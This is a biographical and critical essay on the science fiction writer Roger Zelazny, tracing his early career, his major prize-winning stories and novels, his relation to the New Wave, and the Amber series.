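# Roger Zelazny: his career and his stories of machine minds

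## From Euclid, Ohio, to "A Rose for Ecclesiastes", 1937–1963

Roger Zelazny (1937–1995) was an American writer of science fiction and fantasy who won six Hugo and three Nebula awards, the field's best-known American prizes. Most readers know him for Amber, a ten-novel fantasy series about a royal family whose city is the one real world and Earth one of its shadows. Critics tend to prefer his earlier work. *Zelazny, Roger*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, describes him as a leading figure of the American New Wave, the 1960s movement that favoured literary style, experiment and inner life over engineering and adventure. He drew on psychology, linguistics and especially myth, and his heroes were wisecracking and melancholy. Throughout his career he also wrote, on and off, about machine minds, which here means robots, computers and any other fictional minds that run on machines, including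 a few that were once human. One of these stories, "Home Is the Hangman", won both a Hugo and a Nebula.

### Magazines, prizes and lengths

When Zelazny began selling science fiction in 1962, new writers usually started in the magazines, which paid by the word. *Amazing Stories* and its companion *Fantastic* were at the bottom of the market. Zelazny told Phlogiston, a New Zealand fan magazine, that *Amazing* paid a penny a word. A later editor of the two magazines, writing for the publisher Baen, recalled a maximum of two cents, paid on or after publication. That editor expected to see only stories already rejected by *Playboy*, *Analog*, *Galaxy*, *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* (40 cents a copy in 1963) and other magazines.

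Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for the Hugo each year, so it reflects the taste of committed readers. Members of the American science fiction writers' association choose the Nebula, which was first awarded to works of 1965. Both prizes sort fiction by length. A short story runs up to about 7,500 words, a novelette up to 17,500, and a novella up to 40,000; anything longer is a novel. Zelazny did much of his best early work in novelettes and novellas, though magazines and critics used these terms loosely. The magazine that first printed "A Rose for Ecclesiastes" listed it as a "novelet" on the contents page, while the biographical entry *Zelazny, Roger 1937–1995* calls it a novella.

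### Euclid, Cleveland, New York

Sources disagree about Zelazny's birthplace. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* gives Euclid, Ohio, Kaspar's *Zelazny, Roger Joseph* gives Cleveland, and Morgan's *Roger Zelazny* (2023) gives both. Euclid is a suburb of Cleveland, so the difference is minor. His father, a Polish immigrant, made patterns for a typewriter company. His mother was Irish American, and he was their only child. He attended Noble School, Shore Junior High School and Euclid Senior High School between 1943 and 1955.

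By his own account, Zelazny was about six when he decided he would have done different things with the characters in the stories he read, Doctor Dolittle among them. In high school he edited the newspaper and published poems in the literary magazine, *Eucuyo*. In 1982 he told his friend and biographer Theodore Krulik that he credited Myron Gordon, who taught journalism and recommended him for the editorship, and Ruby Olson, who ran an after-school writing club where the members mostly talked. The science fiction magazines rejected what he sent them, and his one success, "Mr. Fuller's Revolt", appeared in *Literary Cavalcade* in 1954. Then he more or less stopped. He told Phlogiston that he had learned what he could about technique, but a teenager did not know enough about people to describe character, so he would wait until he was older.

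Zelazny began in psychology at Western Reserve University in Cleveland, because the mind interested him and he wanted a subject that could support him while he wrote. His first professors taught Freud, Jung and social theory. Around his third year most of them left, and behaviourists replaced them who, he told Krulik, were more interested in "running rats through mazes". He switched to English and took his BA in 1959. He stayed away from science fiction throughout college and wrote poetry, which won him the university's Finlay Foster prize in 1957 and 1959.

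He went to Columbia University for his master's degree because he already knew how the Cleveland professors thought and wanted to live in New York. He came to specialise in drama by accident. As he told Krulik (2016) in *A Few Words From Roger Zelazny*, the contemporary literature course was full, the registrar told him to take something else, and he picked drama because it cut across all the periods. He started with the Elizabethans and moved on to the Jacobeans, whom he found gorier and more fun, with their clever plots and "no really sympathetic characters". His thesis examined morality and humour in *The Revenger's Tragedy*, a bloody court tragedy full of jokes that scholars then usually credited to Cyril Tourneur. He received the degree in 1962. He also listened to Dave Van Ronk and Bob Dylan in Greenwich Village, and later supposed that the colloquial dialogue in his stories came from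 the city.

### The claims office and the first sales

In 1962 (1963 according to Morgan), he joined the Social Security Administration, the federal agency that runs old-age and disability insurance. He worked on claims in Cleveland until 1965, then on claims policy in Baltimore until he left in 1969 to write full time. A blind caller later influenced "He Who Shapes", but the job mainly supported him while he wrote in the evenings and at weekends. Joseph L. Sanders, who compiled a bibliography of his work, described the routine as writing a story one evening and polishing it the next.

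Poetry was Zelazny's first choice, but he could think of only two Americans who made a living from it, Robert Frost and Carl Sandburg, so he turned to the kind of fiction he had liked as a boy. He read ten science fiction and fantasy paperbacks picked at random, bought a copy of every science fiction magazine on sale, and listed the magazines by what they paid. He sent each story to the best payer first, then worked down the list until an editor bought it or he ran out of magazines. In *Zelazny, Roger 1937–1995* the list is alphabetical, which would put *Amazing* near the top instead of at the bottom. The timing slightly favours that version, because *Amazing* accepted a story little more than a month after he began mailing them out, which is quick if several better-paying editors had to reject it first.

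Zelazny kept his rejected stories in a box and later reread them to see whether he could learn anything from them. He concluded that he had been explaining too much, according to his introduction to "Passion Play", which the fan blog *Roger Zelazny Book Review* (2012) quotes. From then on he tried "to avoid the unnecessarily explicit", to convey character and motive indirectly, and to stop explaining once he had shown something. He saw this partly as a courtesy to readers, since he wanted other writers to treat him the same way.

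Cele Goldsmith, who edited *Amazing* and *Fantastic*, paid Zelazny twenty dollars for his first sale in the spring of 1962. Zelazny recalled that within a few months she also published the first stories of Ursula K. Le Guin, Thomas M. Disch and Piers Anthony. That August, "Passion Play" appeared in *Amazing* and "Horseman!" in *Fantastic*, each about two pages long. The narrator of "Passion Play" is a robot, glad that the wet season is over because damp corrodes its kind. In "Horseman!" War rides into a sleeping village looking for his companions and finds them just before Death arrives. In *Introduction*, a 2001 preface, the novelist Robert Silverberg points out how differently the two stories begin. "Horseman!" piles metaphor on metaphor, while "Passion Play" uses only a simile and some dry comedy about hygiene. Silverberg recognizes Zelazny's mature style in both, though he grants that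 hardly anyone could have done so at the time.

Zelazny sold seventeen stories in his first year. When they piled up at Goldsmith's two magazines, he used the pen name Harrison Denmark. All the stories were short because he had promised himself to try nothing ambitious for a couple of years. Short pieces took less time, and he could learn more techniques from them. During the second year he moved on to novelettes and then novellas, and after that he decided he could manage a book.

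### "A Rose for Ecclesiastes"

The story that made his name does not fit this plan. He wrote it in the autumn of 1961 and submitted it the following summer, according to the interview in Krulik (2016), *A Few Words from Roger Zelazny, Part Five*. It fills thirty-one magazine pages. He could therefore write a novelette before he began his two-page exercises, and the plan is better understood as a way of learning the trade and getting paid for it. F. Brett Cox, who published a study of Zelazny in 2021, suspects that a young man's heartbreak went into the story. In a passage quoted in Rockwood's *Review of Roger Zelazny*, Cox adds that it also came from the mixture of "artistic ambition and commercial goals" that marked Zelazny's whole career.

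The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction (1963) opened its November issue with the story and put it on the cover. The introduction describes Zelazny as an insurance claims examiner with Social Security, a former épée instructor and an "ex-Nike crewman" (the Nike was an anti-aircraft missile, and he had served in the Ohio National Guard). It gives his thesis title in full and reports that he "claims that he is dreadfully lazy and likes beer". It gives his age as 25, though he had turned 26 in May. It also quotes him as saying he had little chance to write until Columbia gave him his degree early in 1962, although the story dates from autumn 1961. A note elsewhere in the issue promises that "we shall hear much more" of him.

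The narrator, Gallinger, is a famous poet and linguist on an expedition to Mars. The Matriarch M'Cwyie admits him to the Temple at Tirellian, where no human has been, and teaches him the High Tongue, the language of the sacred books. The books' gloom reminds him of Ecclesiastes, which he starts translating into Martian as an exercise. He watches a dancer named Braxa perform one of the 2,224 dances of Locar, the Martians' long-dead prophet, and they become lovers. She is nearly two and a half centuries old. A plague "that does not kill" has left the Martian men sterile, and the people have resolved to die out. Then Braxa disappears. Gallinger finds her in the hills and learns that she is pregnant. He fights his way past the Temple guardian, walks in with his boots on, and preaches until morning. He reads Ecclesiastes aloud and argues that human beings heard the same message long ago and went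 on anyway.

M'Cwyie and the Mothers raise their right hands, which means no. Gallinger leaves believing he has failed, but they have rejected extinction. An old prophecy foretold that a holy man would come from the heavens, mock in the Temple and bring life, and Gallinger has fulfilled it exactly. The elders chose Braxa long ago to wait for this man. M'Cwyie says Braxa never managed one part of her duty, which was to love him. Gallinger goes back to the ship and takes forty-four sleeping pills.

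The plot depends on its narrator, Gallinger, being a brilliant reader of texts but a poor judge of people. At six he was already learning Hebrew, Greek, Latin and Aramaic. He has won a Pulitzer Prize, and he overhears a crewmate recall a course that grouped him with Yeats and Eliot. But he decides within minutes that a colleague is in love with him, and he sees himself as Hamlet and the expedition's commander, Emory, as Claudius. Emory turns out to have lost a Japanese wife he was never allowed to marry, and he sends Gallinger to look for Braxa knowing that it may end his own career. Gallinger similarly misjudges the Martians when he understands what their raised hands mean but mistakes the question they are answering.

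Zelazny's years of poetry show in the story's allusions to Blake and Rimbaud, in the verses that Gallinger writes for Braxa, and in its central object, the rose. M'Cwyie admires one of Gallinger's poems but does not understand the word "flower", because Mars has never had any, so Gallinger asks the ship's botanist to grow a rose. It blooms on the day he goes to look for Braxa, and by the time he starts preaching it lies at M'Cwyie's right hand with everyone staring at it. The debt to Jacobean drama is harder to prove, and Zelazny told Krulik that he had hardly considered such influences. Still, Gallinger would fit into the plays Zelazny studied, as a vain, clever man who believes he is controlling events while others control him, and who keeps joking through his downfall.

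Scripture shapes the story's plot as well as its mood. According to Ecclesiastes, there is nothing new under the sun, and M'Cwyie tells Gallinger that by mocking those words as he read them, he showed her people something new. God tells Moses to take off his shoes because he stands on holy ground, and M'Cwyie made Gallinger remove his boots on the first visit, but the prophecy requires a man who keeps them on. Gallinger's father, a preacher, wanted him to be a missionary. Gallinger refused, yet he ends up converting M'Cwyie's people with a sermon he does not believe.

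Zelazny knew that the story's Mars was out of date. It has breathable air, red deserts and an ancient dying race, like the Mars of the Edgar Rice Burroughs and Leigh Brackett adventures he had grown up on. He told Krulik in 1982 that the story was nostalgia, not satire, and that he wrote it at the last moment when a writer could get away with such a setting. He remembered fly-by photographs as already existing by late 1961, but the first close pictures of Mars came from Mariner 4 in 1965. His account of his intention still seems reliable, because the magazine's editors noticed the nostalgia in 1963. They wrote in their introduction that "All the elements of Classical Old-Fashioned Science Fiction are here" and praised him for giving readers "new lamps for old".

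The story earned Zelazny his first Hugo nomination. A few years later it appeared in the first volume of *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame*, the writers' association's anthology of twenty-six classic stories. *Roger Zelazny by F. Brett Cox*, a review of Cox's study, mentions a 2012 poll by the trade magazine *Locus* in which voters ranked the story third among the novelettes of the twentieth century. The critic Thomas D. Clareson said that the story "revitalized science fiction".

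Critics have also read it as a story of growth, among them Carl B. Yoke, another early critic of Zelazny. *Zelazny, Roger 1937–1995* attributes a dramatic change of personality to the suicide attempt. That change is hard to find in the text, which ends with Gallinger waking in the dispensary, getting himself to a porthole and watching Mars blur through his tears. Any change comes earlier. Over dinner, before the last drive into the hills, Emory tells him he has been "downright civil on occasion" in the past couple of months. And when M'Cwyie calls him a holy man, the poet, who had expected more prizes for his work on Mars, answers that he is second-rate.

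## The New Wave years and three prize-winning books, 1964–1968

In 1965 Zelazny serialized his first novel in a magazine and published the novella "He Who Shapes" and two novelettes, "The Furies" and "The Doors of His Face, the Lamps of His Mouth". Cox calls the year "a genuine annus mirabilis" in a passage quoted in *Alvaro Zinos-Amaro Reviews Roger Zelazny by F. Brett Cox*. By Cox's count, Zelazny had eight Hugo nominations and seven Nebula nominations by the World Science Fiction Convention of 1968, and had won each prize twice. The novelist Theodore Sturgeon thought "The Furies" a "tour de force", but the editor Frederik Pohl turned it down for *Galaxy* because he found it hard to follow and doubted that it was worth the effort.

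These were also the years of the New Wave. Whether Zelazny belonged to it depends a good deal on which New Wave one means.

### A British magazine and an American mood

Reviewers of science fiction borrowed the term "new wave", a translation of *nouvelle vague*, from film critics, who used it for the cinema of Godard and Truffaut. According to SF Encyclopedia's *New Wave*, the movement's basic belief was that science fiction "could and should be taken seriously as literature". Many of its writers shared the late 1960s' interest in drugs, sex and Eastern religions, and were far gloomier about the future than the older magazine writers. Some of their experiments were new only to science fiction. John Brunner, for instance, modelled the narrative technique of *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968) on John Dos Passos's novels of the 1930s.

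In Britain the movement centred on the magazine *New Worlds*. Michael Moorcock became its editor with the May/June 1964 issue and published dense, metaphorical stories about psychology, especially those by J. G. Ballard and Brian Aldiss. Ballard had argued in 1962 that science fiction should give up space travel, aliens and galactic wars, and "inner space" became a catchphrase of the period. The July issue, *Volume 51 Number 173* (1967), shows how far the magazine had moved from the pulps. It had support from the Arts Council of Great Britain and included a serial by Thomas M. Disch, a piece by Ballard and Pamela Zoline's "The Heat Death of the Universe".

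The Americans had no such magazine. Judith Merril, the anthologist who did most to promote the new writing, said in 1967 that the American counterpart was "less cohesive" as a school and perhaps more widespread. The American movement's best-known book was *Dangerous Visions*, Harlan Ellison's large 1967 anthology, to which Zelazny contributed. In *Reinvention and revolution in 1960s science fiction*, Wolfe treats that anthology and Moorcock's magazine as the emblems of the two countries' movements. Wolfe also notes that the new writers kept alluding to space opera, alien invasion and planetary adventure, often with irony. That fits Zelazny, who had just made his name with a story set on an out-of-date Mars.

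### "He Who Shapes" and the first Nebulas

"He Who Shapes" ran in *Amazing* in January and February 1965, and Ace Books published a longer version as *The Dream Master* in 1966. Its protagonist, Charles Render, is a psychiatrist who uses a machine to enter and control his patients' dreams. He builds each dream around the patient's trouble, makes the patient live through it, and discusses it with them afterwards. The story opens in a dream about the assassination of Julius Caesar. The patient, a politician, is afraid of assassins and rather flattered by the idea of them, so Render has the conspirators ignore Caesar and kill Antony. The scene draws on the two subjects Zelazny had studied, psychology and Elizabethan drama.

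Eileen Shallot, a psychiatrist blind from birth, wants to do Render's kind of work. A therapist who has never seen anything could not manage the images in other people's dreams, so she asks him to enter her mind and teach her to see. Render knows that a patient with a strong enough will can take control of the dream, but he agrees, partly out of vanity. As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes it, his efforts to cope with her madness from within expose his own failings, and he ends up trapped.

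Eileen's blindness came from Zelazny's day job. Warren Lapine, a publisher who knew him, tells the story in Ward (2018), *Interview with Dr. Christopher S. Kovacs and Warren Lapine*. Zelazny had begun "He Who Shapes" when he talked on the telephone with a woman about her Social Security case. He noticed nothing unusual in the conversation, and then learned that she was blind. "After I hung up, I thought: That's it," he recalled. Lapine says Zelazny had not yet invented Eileen, but Zelazny's next sentence, that "the character of Eileen" had to be blind, suggests that he had, and that the call added only her blindness. Lapine also places the call in Baltimore, but Cleveland is more likely, because Zelazny worked there until 1965 and *Amazing* began the serial in January of that year.

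The call solved a plot problem. Render can shape other patients' dreams because they bring their own pictures and he rearranges them. Eileen has none, so everything she sees comes from him, and each session gives her more material and more power. Her name also serves the plot. In the same interview, Christopher Kovacs, who wrote a literary biography of Zelazny and annotated his stories, says that Eileen has many layers, "like any good shallot or onion", and that several are Arthurian. The most obvious is Tennyson's Lady of Shalott, who may look at the world only in a mirror and dies after she looks at it directly.

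"He Who Shapes" won a Nebula for best novella in the prize's first year, and "The Doors of His Face, the Lamps of His Mouth" won for best novelette. Damon Knight, who edited the anthology of winners, noted that "The Doors of His Face" had received more votes than all the other nominees in its category combined. Its narrator, Carlton Davits, once ruined himself trying to catch a three-hundred-foot sea monster in the oceans of Venus. Now he joins his former lover Jean Luharich's expedition as a baitman, the diver who sets the lure. He jokes constantly, and in the end he helps her overcome the terror that had frozen him. The title comes from the description of Leviathan in the Book of Job, and the hunt comes from *Moby-Dick*. Zelazny meant the story, like "A Rose for Ecclesiastes", as a farewell to the romantic planets of older science fiction.

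### "...And Call Me Conrad"

Zelazny's first novel appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in October and November 1965. Ace published a fuller text in 1966 as *This Immortal*. In the novel, nuclear war has ruined the Earth, most of the surviving humans live elsewhere and work for the blue-skinned Vegans, and the planet is mainly of interest to Vegan tourists. Conrad Nomikos runs the department that looks after its monuments. He limps, his face is half ruined, and he is far older than his official records show. When an important Vegan, Cort Myshtigo, arrives to write a book about the ruins, Conrad has to guide him. Conrad long ago led a violent campaign against the Vegans under another name, and some of his old political allies want Myshtigo dead. Conrad wants to know what Myshtigo is really doing before he lets anybody kill him.

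The tour takes the party from one monster or mad cult to the next. Conrad closely resembles Herakles, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reads the plot as a disguised version of the hero's Labours. Zelazny never settles what Conrad is. At the start his wife calls him a *kallikanzaros*, a destructive goblin of Greek folklore, and he may be a mutant, a demigod or only a very durable man. Conrad talks like a private detective, and much of the novel's effect comes from the contrast between that voice and the events it describes, because he is easier to believe in when he shrugs off his own legend.

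The novel tied with Frank Herbert's *Dune* for the Hugo at the 1966 World Science Fiction Convention in Cleveland, close to where Zelazny had grown up. According to Rockwood, the result greatly impressed the young novelist Samuel R. Delany, who was there. The book has lasted reasonably well alongside *Dune*. The Library of America, which publishes standard editions of American literature, included it under its magazine title among the eight novels it chose to represent the science fiction of the 1960s, as Los Angeles Review of Books' *American Science Fiction* lists them.

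### *Lord of Light*

The third book is the most ambitious. The starship *Star of India* has brought colonists from "vanished Urath" to a planet whose native energy beings the settlers call demons (Glenn, 2017, in *New Wave Sci-Fi 75 (12)*). Crew members defeat these beings, develop godlike powers, and take the names and roles of the Hindu gods. They also have machines that move a mind from an old body into a new one. They keep this technology to themselves and rule the passengers' descendants through a caste system. Reincarnation is therefore real, and the gods decide who gets it. Their agents examine each applicant's mind, and a person who has displeased Heaven may come back as an animal.

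Sam, one of the original crew, wants to give the machines to everybody. He fights the gods by preaching a rival religion, Buddhism, to undermine Heaven's authority. Like Gallinger in his sermon on Mars, he does not believe what he preaches. In the chapter "Death and the Executioner", an assassin comes to kill Sam, stays to listen, and attains the enlightenment that Sam has only pretended to have. BookBrainz's *Lord of Light* records that this chapter and "Dawn" came out as novelettes in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in the spring of 1967. The order of the novel's chapters can confuse readers, because the first takes place near the end of the story and most of the rest go back to explain it. Zelazny leaves readers to work this out.

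Zelazny chose the Hindu gods because other American writers had rarely used them, whereas the Greek and Norse gods were overused. The novelist Andre Norton, a friend from the Cleveland area, gave him reference books. He wanted the result to pass as either science fiction or fantasy. In a letter that Kovacs quotes in Ward, he says he meant "to destroy whatever distinction may exist" between the two, and that if anyone ever showed him a satisfactory definition he would try to break it in his next story. Every miracle in the book, such as a god's power to kill with a look, has a technical cause, but the characters and the narrator describe it in the language of scripture, and after a while the explanation makes little difference.

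*Lord of Light* won the 1968 Hugo at the convention in Oakland. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it Zelazny's "most sustained single tale", but it has always had critics, including admirers of his other work. The novelist Jo Walton opens *Fantasy disguised as science fiction disguised as fantasy* (2009) by saying that she has never liked it, and contrasts its all-knowing narrator with the wisecracking first-person narrators of his other books. In Apocalypse Later's *Lord of Light* (2020), the reviewer liked *This Immortal* but found its faults worse in the later novel. Cox also discusses two more recent complaints about Zelazny's fiction, its female characters and its borrowing from other people's cultures. *Lord of Light* is open to both complaints. Its religion is a fraud that a ship's crew commits against the passengers, and Zelazny learned about Hinduism from books.

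### The hero who gets away, and the one who does not

Conrad and Sam are nearly the same character. Each has lived for centuries under several names, has a violent political past, and prefers joking to making claims about himself. *Dani Zweig's Belated Reviews* quotes the opening of *Lord of Light*, in which Sam's followers call him Mahasamatman and consider him a god. He "preferred to drop the Maha- and the -atman", and he neither claims to be a god nor denies it. The language shifts from scriptural to casual within two sentences. Zelazny uses this contrast throughout both books, and not everyone liked it. When the critic James Blish reviewed the first Amber novel a few years later, he wrote that the mixture of poetry and slang "is not jarring here", which implies that he found it jarring elsewhere.

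Long life also had a practical use in these characters. Lapine points out that an immortal can comment on events from outside his own period, which gives the author much freedom. Kovacs traces Zelazny's interest in immortality to his teens, when he read Greek and Roman myths, expected to live forever and wondered what it would be like to watch everybody else grow old. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is more critical, calling the typical Zelazny hero "an astonishingly sophisticated wish-fulfilment" who is lonely, sentimental and able to change into something higher whenever the plot requires it.

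Like these men, Render is witty, vain, famous and powerful, at least inside other people's heads, but he has no higher state to change into and breaks when the plot demands one. The Encyclopedia calls the book a "counter-myth" for this reason. In the other two novels the hero draws his strength from a myth, Conrad from the Labours and Sam from the Buddha's life. In *The Dream Master* the legends belong largely to Eileen, and Render enters them without understanding how much they appeal to him. He also has an ordinary grief, over the deaths of his wife and daughter in a car crash, and it matters more than anything he says about himself. The novelist and reviewer Joanna Russ asked whether Zelazny would ever write "the inside stories of his stories", and whether he could. Of these three books, *The Dream Master* is the best evidence that he could. Zelazny's rule against explaining anything he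 had already shown may be one reason she asked.

Other critics objected to the myths themselves. Blish and the Austrian critic Franz Rottensteiner doubted that fixed, ancient patterns had any place in a literature about change. Zelazny answered them in a 1967 convention speech, drawing on the Canadian critic Northrop Frye, who had argued that modern ironic fiction tends to move back towards myth. That idea suits Zelazny's own fiction, in which demigods crack jokes. The scholar Darko Suvin took the objection furthest. In *The SF Novel in 1969* (2022), he judges science fiction novels by how well they use the possibilities peculiar to the genre, and by that test he classes most of Zelazny as "eclectic mythological Fantasy". The description is fair, and Zelazny might have accepted it, but it is a criticism only if one accepts the border between science fiction and fantasy that he was trying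 to remove.

### Was he New Wave?

According to Kovacs, Zelazny denied that he was part of the New Wave and even that it existed. His denial proves little, because almost everyone else did the same. The earliest firm example of the term in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *New Wave* is from 1968, in which Aldiss, one of the movement's two British pioneers, says that he is "no part of the new wave". Disch later wrote that the term had never meant anything.

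Lapine argues that Zelazny contributed nothing to the New Wave. In his view, critics included Zelazny because he was so literate, though he never shared the movement's "scorched earth policy" towards older science fiction. Lapine adds that the movement was disowning him by the time *Lord of Light* came out, and that *New Worlds* published a "brutal negative review" of the novel. He does not say who wrote the review or when it ran, and the magazine's contents suggest a less complete break. *New Worlds* printed "For a Breath I Tarry" in March 1966. In October it ran "Divine Madness", in which a man lives through a stretch of time backwards, and which the reviewer at Galactic Journey considered a departure for Zelazny. It reviewed *The Dream Master* in January 1967. The July 1967 issue, with Disch, Ballard and Zoline, also contained Zelazny's "In the House of the Dead", so the magazine was still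 publishing him in the year *Lord of Light* came out, even if it did attack the novel.

Lapine is right on the larger point if "New Wave" means the programme of *New Worlds*. Ballard wanted to be rid of starships and aliens, and Zelazny was fond of both. In a review of an anthology by Kingsley Amis, included in jgballard.ca's *Golden age sf reviewed*, Ballard wrote that American science fiction had "veered away into interplanetary fantasy" while the British explored inner space, and he named Zelazny among his American examples. "He Who Shapes" is an awkward exception, since it is about a man who gets lost in a patient's mind, and hardly any story of the period goes further into inner space.

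Algis Budrys, who reviewed books for *Galaxy*, understood the New Wave more broadly. In October 1967 he named Zelazny with Delany, Aldiss and Ballard as the leaders of a new kind of science fiction. The same issue carried Zelazny's "Damnation Alley", a motorcycle adventure to which Steve (2025), in *SF Diary Review*, gives five stars. Budrys heard echoes in the new writers of Philip K. Dick, Walter Miller and especially Fritz Leiber, all Americans who had made their names in the magazines. On that view the New Wave grew out of older science fiction and did not have to reject it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explicitly distinguishes the British New Wave from the American one. It counts Zelazny as a leading figure of the American New Wave but finds no significant connection between him and the British one, which is slightly too strong given the stories in *New Worlds*. Despite Zelazny's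 denials, Kovacs credits him with bringing the movement mythology, sarcastic heroes, experiments in form, a poet's ear and great economy.

"In the House of the Dead", which *New Worlds* had published, became part of *Creatures of Light and Darkness*, a 1969 novel about Egyptian gods. Cox thinks the book is a deliberate parody of the New Wave, and Zelazny later suggested the same.

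## Amber, full-time writing and Santa Fe, 1969–1995

Zelazny left the Social Security Administration on 1 May 1969 to write full time. He had promised himself he would stay until his writing earned as much as the job did, but he told Phlogiston that when it did, he "sort of chickened out" and worked another year. A couple of years earlier, at a convention, he had bought Robert Silverberg a few drinks and asked what he was doing wrong in selling his stories. Silverberg mainly recommended getting a good agent, because the business side of writing eventually takes up the writing time.

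### Living by the word

Zelazny liked short fiction best, but it could not support him. He reckoned that the twenty dollars he got for his first story in 1962 would be worth eighty or ninety in the mid-1990s, when a story of almost the same length brought him a hundred. After inflation, his rate had barely risen in thirty years of fame, and he admitted to Phlogiston that magazines were partly paying for his name.

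Zelazny could sell a novel several times over, as he did with *The Hand of Oberon*, the fourth Amber book. According to the checklist in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, *Galaxy* serialized it from May to September 1976, Doubleday published the hardcover that year, and the Science Fiction Book Club included it in two different omnibus volumes in 1979.

Money had begun to affect Zelazny's writing before he left his job. Damon Knight thought he could place "He Who Shapes" with a major hardcover publisher if it were longer, so Zelazny padded some of the scenes, but the publisher turned it down anyway. He also expanded "Damnation Alley", and in both cases he preferred the short version. According to *Roger Zelazny by F. Brett Cox*, *Today We Choose Faces* (1973) has a more linear storyline than he intended because his editor worried that the fragmented form would confuse readers. *The Dead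 Man's Brother*, a crime novel he wrote in 1971, was not published until 2009.

For years Zelazny's rule was to sit down four times a day and write at least three sentences each time, on the theory that one of them would get him to keep writing. Kovacs told Ward that Zelazny aimed for about 2,000 words a day and wrote in a reclining chair with a portable typewriter on his lap, because he had noticed that older writers got varicose veins.

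*Jack of Shadows* (1971) is about a vengeful loner on a world that keeps one face to its sun. Zelazny later described it as "a more workmanlike job", meaning that he had known exactly what he wanted to do and how to do it. According to Rockwood, Cox suggests the remark as a motto for the decade that followed.

### How Amber works

*Nine Princes in Amber* (1970) opens with a man waking up in a hospital on Earth with no memory. He learns that his sister had him committed, goes to see her, and pretends to know far more than he does. He is Corwin, a prince of Amber. His father, King Oberon, has disappeared, and his brother Eric has taken the throne.

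Earth and all other worlds are Shadows of Amber, and they grow more distorted the farther they lie from it. Each of their cities is "a reflection of a shadow of some phase of Amber", in a line quoted by the Ohio Center for the Book. Members of the royal family walk the Pattern, a long, winding design under the castle, from one end to the other. Anyone who completes it can travel through Shadow by changing the surroundings one detail at a time, adding a tree or altering the colour of the sky, until they match the place the traveller has in mind. The characters cannot settle whether the traveller finds that place or creates it.

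The Trumps are quicker. They are cards resembling a Tarot deck, and each shows a portrait of a relative or, in some cases, a place. A person who concentrates on a relative's card can speak to that relative and, if the relative agrees, step through to join them.

The Courts of Chaos lie at the far end of Shadow, and their nobles have their own equivalent of the Pattern. Later books reveal that Chaos is older than Amber and just as fundamental, although the early chapters suggest that Amber alone sustains reality. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the resulting universe as "both cyclical and eternally insecure".

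Zelazny told Krulik in 1982 that he worked out Amber's system as he wrote, rather than designing it first. He did not know what would follow the hospital scene. When Corwin learned about his sister, Zelazny realized that she really was Corwin's sister, that there must be more siblings, and that he would have to describe a large family without stopping the story each time one appeared. He thought of a gallery of portraits, found it awkward, and changed it to a deck of cards. Such an unusual deck needed a purpose, so he made the cards a means of communication and transport. That required other worlds for the relatives to be in. He reasoned that if people could cross between such worlds, one had to be the original, and he pictured it at the centre of a set of rings. Corwin's amnesia let Zelazny explain all this as he went, since Corwin knows no more than the reader does.

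Blish praised the book for its "real originality and zest", and he accepted its mixture of poetry and slang because Corwin leads a double life. The best criticism of the series, in *Graham Sleight's Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Sleight, 2011), concerns its central idea that reality is flexible. Sleight enjoys the casual borrowings from *Hamlet* and the Tarot but finds the series a little safe beside George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*, because where reality is so flexible, "bad events might not count". For example, Eric has Corwin's eyes burned out in the first book, which is as brutal as anything in Martin, but they grow back.

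### Ten books and a contract

Zelazny wrote *Nine Princes in Amber* between April 1966 and February 1967, three years before Doubleday published it. He wrote it and *Lord of Light* one after the other, while he still had a government salary. Because the Amber novel came out the year after he quit his job, it can be mistaken for the first product of his need for money. Rockwood gives "a deliberate shift toward more commercial writing" as Cox's own view, but in the longer passage that Zinos-Amaro quotes, Cox attributes that conclusion to other people and answers it.

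Zelazny told Phlogiston that he had expected to write one Amber book and perhaps a sequel, though Kovacs believes he had a trilogy in mind from the start. *The Guns of Avalon* followed in 1972, *Sign of the Unicorn* in 1975 and *The Hand of Oberon* in 1976. In the last of these, Corwin meets a version of Zelazny himself, a lean, pipe-smoking dungeon guard named Roger who is writing "a philosophical romance shot through with elements of horror and morbidity". By then Zelazny was getting tired of Amber. According to Kovacs in Ward, Zelazny wrote the fifth book, *The Courts of Chaos* (1978), to get out of his contract with Doubleday.

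Zelazny returned to Amber in 1985 with *Trumps of Doom*, the first of five novels about Corwin's son Merlin, who has built a thinking machine called Ghostwheel. Readers had been asking for more, he had more to tell, and Avon Books offered a substantial advance. He also repaired a few omissions. Corwin never kept his promise to show Amber to Bill Roth, a lawyer friend on Earth, so Merlin takes him there. Women have larger roles and more freedom in these books. *Trumps of Doom* won the *Locus* award for best fantasy novel, but the main science fiction magazines hardly reviewed the second series. Sleight and the Encyclopedia both rate the first five books higher.

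Zelazny incorporated himself as the Amber Corporation. Krulik dates this to 1969 and Cox to 31 July 1980, and Cox's exact date is easier to believe. In July 1990 Zelazny told Krulik by telephone that he had enough material for three more Amber novels after the tenth. The tenth, *Prince of Chaos* (1991), was the last, though he began to continue the story in a handful of short pieces.

It is hard to tell what Zelazny thought of Amber. Lapine told Ward that Zelazny once said in an interview that it was supposed to be a straightforward adventure story, "nothing more", but before publication replaced the sentence with a remark about how gratifying the fans' response was. But he also told Lapine that other writers were welcome to use any of his worlds except Amber. (After his death his estate authorized a series of prequels by John Gregory Betancourt, over the protests of Martin, Neil Gaiman and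 other friends.) A few months before he died, the audience at the Phlogiston interview asked for his five favourites among his novels. He named *This Immortal*, *Lord of Light*, *Doorways in the Sand*, *Eye of Cat* and *A Night in the Lonesome October*, but none of the ten Amber books, which had made him financially secure.

### Santa Fe and *Eye of Cat*

Zelazny had lived in Baltimore only because the Social Security Administration had its headquarters there. Some years after leaving his job there, he decided that staying was silly, since all he needed was an agent in New York, and around 1975 he moved his family to Santa Fe, New Mexico. Money from the film of *Damnation Alley* (1977) helped pay for their house, which stood at about 7,000 feet, eighteen miles from a ski basin. The film has little to do with his story, and KPFA, the Berkeley radio station that interviewed him in those years,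 calls it dreadful. "I didn't think much of the film, but I took their money," he told Phlogiston.

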